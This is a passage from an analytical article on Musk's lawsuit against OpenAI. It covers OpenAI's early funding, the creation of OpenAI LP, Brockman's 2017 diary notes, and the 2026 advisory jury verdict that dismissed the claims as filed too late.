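At first, OpenAI struggled without the money Musk had promised. OpenAI says Reid Hoffman gave money for salaries and operations, but it has not said how much. Altman testified that Musk had "abandoned" OpenAI and put it in "a very difficult place" (Desmarais, 2026). The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring" with "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million.

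Altman described a much healthier position on 17 December 2018, when he wrote to Musk that OpenAI "should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth". This and his 2026 testimony could both be true if the 2018 donations had ended the emergency, but he had reasons to sound confident to a former backer and to stress hardship to a jury. He may also have been counting money he expected from investors, since he had sent Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP that August. Either way, the email is hard to reconcile with Semafor's account of a nonprofit that could no longer cover its costs because Musk had left.

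The money Musk stopped giving also looks too small to have been the main cause. If he had gone on giving $5 million a quarter, OpenAI would have had another $35 million by the time it announced the for-profit arm in March 2019. His $20 million for 2018 would have covered two-fifths of the fundraising shortfall. But according to its 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI's board was then considering how to attract $10 billion, the amount that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought AGI would require. Even Musk's full $1 billion would have been a tenth of that. Musk himself emailed the three men on 26 December 2018 that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

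Brockman also wanted a for-profit before Musk had missed a payment. On 21 July 2017 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit through the end of the year and become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018. The founders were responding to the cost of computing for their Dota project, more than a year before OpenAI decided to build on transformers, the decision Semafor emphasized. Newer models then made computing costs a far worse problem. OpenAI says in its counterclaims that GPT-3, released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as the first GPT model of 2018.

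Staff were another growing expense. In January 2018 Brockman wanted OpenAI to grow from about 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 by the end of 2020, and he told Musk that it was losing people almost entirely over pay. OpenAI LP could offer employees a share of any profits, which a charity could not. The founders' own financial interests may also have mattered. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should "flip to a for profit".

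There is some evidence that OpenAI could have raised more as a charity. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, OpenAI director Holden Karnofsky disliked the move to a for-profit and had potentially offered a more substantial sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Zilis gave no amount. It seems unlikely that any donor would have matched what investors could provide. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 was more than seven times what all of OpenAI's donors gave in five years.

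Musk's departure may have helped bring about OpenAI LP for reasons that had little to do with his money. In November 2017, Brockman could not see how to turn OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight" with him. Three months later Musk left the board, and the remaining directors later approved the new company.

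## What the lawsuit tested and what it left undecided

Nearly five years after OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, Musk sued over it. He told the court that his co-founders had taken his money for a charity, assured him it would stay one, and then enriched themselves, an account that differed from Semafor's. The case tested his account in public, but neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether it was true.

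### From 26 claims to three

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He dropped that case on 11 June, the day before a hearing on whether it had a sufficient legal basis. On 5 August he sued again, this time in federal court, and in November he added Microsoft as a defendant. In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI wrote that Musk and his AI company, xAI, had brought 26 claims against it in all.

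Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed 13 of the claims early on, including racketeering, false advertising and breach of an express contract, and let five proceed to discovery. In October 2025, Musk dropped one of the five, breach of an implied contract, along with the allegation that the founders had made a binding agreement. Two fraud claims did not reach the jury either, and the antitrust claims were left for a possible later phase. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that the jurors received three claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and, against Microsoft alone, aiding and abetting the breach.

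The charitable trust claim was the most important. A charity can normally spend a general donation on anything within its mission, but a gift for a specific purpose can create a trust that binds the charity to that purpose. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) reports that the judge contrasted a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease with a gift to the hospital generally. Musk argued that he had given money specifically for safe, open-source AI that would benefit humanity and not enrich any person. OpenAI replied that he had supported the nonprofit generally.

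OpenAI's founding papers support Musk's case only a little. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In April 2020 OpenAI amended this to say it would seek to "distribute" the technology. The change supports Musk's complaint that OpenAI had moved away from openness, but "when applicable" had always given OpenAI wide discretion. OpenAI also argued that a charity makes such commitments to everyone, so those commitments could not turn one donor's gifts into a special trust.

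Musk's right to bring the claim was also in doubt. The state attorney general normally polices charities, and Musk had asked for permission to sue in the attorney general's place but didn't get it. OpenAI said he had no standing because he gave through donor-advised funds and Y Combinator, which owned the money by the time it reached OpenAI. The judge still sent the claim to trial.

### Musk's version, step by step

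Nobody disputed that Musk had given to a charity. The disagreement began with what his co-founders told him after talks about a for-profit collapsed in September 2017.

Musk relied on two messages from that month. In an email, Altman said he was "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". In the other message, Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to "continue with the non-profit structure" and that Altman was happy to keep it too. She was passing on what others had said, and she later became a plaintiff in the case and the mother of four of Musk's children. But she wrote the message years before the lawsuit, so there is little reason to doubt that Musk was told this.

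At a hearing in January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had assured Musk about the nonprofit structure. She was deciding whether to hold a trial, so she needed to find only that jurors could reasonably side with him. Earlier in the case she had called it a "toss-up" whether Musk had identified legally binding promises. The wording of the September 2017 messages weakens his case, because being enthusiastic about a structure, or wanting to continue with it, is a preference and doesn't commit anyone to keeping it. Neither man said how long the nonprofit would operate without a for-profit arm.

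Musk also said he had kept giving because of these assurances. That can be true of only a small part of the money, because his quarterly gifts had stopped before either message and his later payments were mostly for OpenAI's rent. OpenAI said it had not asked him for any contributions after he left the board.

Finally, Musk said he had concluded only in late 2022 that his co-founders had deceived him. In October 2022 he texted Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it a "bait and switch". At trial he said the actual breach came in 2023, when OpenAI gave Microsoft valuable rights to its technology and a larger share of its profits. OpenAI's earlier deals with Microsoft, in 2019 and 2021, had not seemed like a problem to him.

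### Brockman's diary

Musk's best evidence of deceit came from Brockman's private notes of 6 November 2017. By then Musk had asked his co-founders to "commit" to the nonprofit. OpenAI says committing meant giving him two more board seats, agreeing to stay for a period and signing a promise not to recruit colleagues.

Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". "B-corp" was the founders' shorthand for a public benefit corporation. He thought Musk could "correctly" say that "we weren't honest with him in the end". He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, which he called "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk made almost the same accusation when he testified, telling jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity", OPB reported.

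OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever were working out whether they could honestly accept Musk's conditions, decided they could not, and never accepted them. This fits the remark about a lie quite well. Brockman was writing about something he should avoid saying, and in the next lines he drafted a more truthful statement, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. The explanation fits the remark about honesty less well, because OpenAI also says the pair's preference for a for-profit "was not a secret" and that they had shared it with Musk and his key staff. If so, it is hard to see why Brockman expected Musk to be right in accusing them of hiding it.

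The notes were also written about six weeks after the assurances. They show what Brockman wanted in November but can't prove that he was insincere in September. The founders also hadn't settled on a plan. In the same notes, Sutskever said he had some preference for a B-corp but "can be made happy in the non-profit world", and Altman offered to work out a B-corp if the other two would be unhappy without one. Brockman ranked a B-corp with a suitable control structure first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting to do their own thing third. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for another 16 months, and the nonprofit continued to exist after it announced the company in 2019. This was a milder change than the outright conversion Brockman had described as stealing, although it did go ahead without Musk.

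Both sides used this material selectively. Musk's lawyers quoted the line that "we truly want the b-corp" without Sutskever's more relaxed remark just before it. They had similarly trimmed the notes of the September 2017 call. OpenAI released long extracts from Brockman's notes only after Musk's lawyers had quoted them. In October 2025 it overstated its case by telling the court there was "no evidence" that the co-founders had misled Musk in 2017, when Musk already had the diary.

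### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered that Musk had no objection to a for-profit as such. He had tried to set one up in 2017, with himself in control and holding most of the shares. This weakens his claim that he donated on condition that nobody would get rich. It does not disprove the claim, since the 2017 company never operated and he could have meant his donations for the charity alone. But his attempt makes it hard to believe that the founders shared an understanding that OpenAI would never have shareholders.

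Musk also knew about OpenAI LP before the public did. Altman sent him draft terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. According to OpenAI, Musk responded by asking Altman to "be explicit" that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In 2022, Altman reminded him that he had not wanted the equity OpenAI offered him when it set up the arm. A person who thought his charity was being stolen would probably have objected in 2019. Musk answered that he was objecting to the later, larger deal of 2023. His silence in 2019, when investors' returns were capped and Microsoft had not yet invested, does not show that he would have accepted that deal.

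OpenAI told the jury that Musk was suing because he was a jealous competitor. Musk had tried to keep evidence about xAI, including its February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets, out of the trial. In a March order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" and said his credibility and possible financial incentives were directly at issue. It barred only a "mini-trial" about xAI itself. Musk's motive is a good reason to be careful with his testimony, but it doesn't change what Brockman wrote in 2017.

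The unjust enrichment claim raised the question of who had profited, which relates to a secondary claim in Semafor's article that Altman had taken no stake in the for-profit arm. Piedmont Exedra put Brockman's equity at $30 billion and Sutskever's at $7 billion, but gave no equity figure for Altman. The complaint about Altman was that OpenAI had made multimillion-dollar deals with companies in which he and Brockman were heavily invested. This doesn't contradict Semafor, but it weakens the impression a reader might take from the article that Altman had nothing to gain, since he could profit from OpenAI's business without owning any of OpenAI.

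### The trial and the deadline

The trial opened with jury selection on 27 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* reported that many prospective jurors had a poor opinion of both Musk and Altman, and that some particularly disliked Musk for his work in the Trump administration. The nine who served heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit structure dismantled. He also wanted OpenAI's charitable arm to be paid a sum that news outlets put at between about $130 billion and $150 billion.

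Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that the jurors began deliberating at 8:30 in the morning on 18 May and finished at 10:23. Judge Gonzalez Rogers was free to reject their unanimous verdict because the jury was only advisory, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public.

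They could be so quick because the first question on the form was about the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. The time limit runs from when a person knows, or should know, that he has a claim. Counting that limit back from the day Musk sued gives a cutoff date for each claim. If he knew or should have known about a claim before its cutoff date, he sued too late.

| Claim | Time limit | Date Musk sued | Cutoff date |
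|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

Musk therefore needed the jurors to believe that nothing before August 2021 should have alerted him. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color". Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly cited a September 2020 tweet in which Musk said Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Musk also made his last rent payment that month, and he said he stopped paying because he no longer trusted Altman. By his own account, he was suspicious almost a year before the earliest cutoff.

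Musk probably did not lose the case by dropping his state suit and starting again. The three-year period that began in September 2020 had already ended when he first sued, in February 2024.

The deadline made both sides' cases awkward to argue. Musk had to play down everything OpenAI did before 2021, even though his account of being deceived began in 2017. The defendants had to argue that he should have recognized his claims years earlier, while denying any wrongdoing.

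### What the jurors did not decide

The verdict form had eight questions. The jurors answered yes to the first and third, which asked whether Musk had brought the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims too late. The form then required them to skip the rest. They never reached the Microsoft claim, which the judge dismissed, although SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jurors had rejected it as late. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not reach the defense of "unclean hands", in which OpenAI argued that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff for a rival effort should count against him.

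There is no finding on whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly. A lawyer quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* said the case was decided on timing. The jurors rejected Musk's position that he had sued in time, which counts against his claim that he had no reason to suspect anything until late 2022, but they did not have to say whether he actually knew or merely should have known. The verdict is compatible both with OpenAI's account, in which nobody ever promised to remain only a nonprofit, and with one in which the co-founders misled Musk in 2017 and he then waited too long to sue.

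Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" that set "a precedent to loot charities", and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because when Musk should have known of the alleged wrongdoing is a question of fact, and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn such findings. But this jury was only advisory, which complicates the appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher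 court, so the decision that has to be defended on appeal is the judge's own.

Winning on the deadline would reopen the questions that the jurors skipped, but it would not by itself prove Musk's account of events. Swift (2026) reported that the antitrust claims might go to a second phase, but those claims concern competition in the AI industry and are unlikely to show what Altman and Brockman meant in September 2017.
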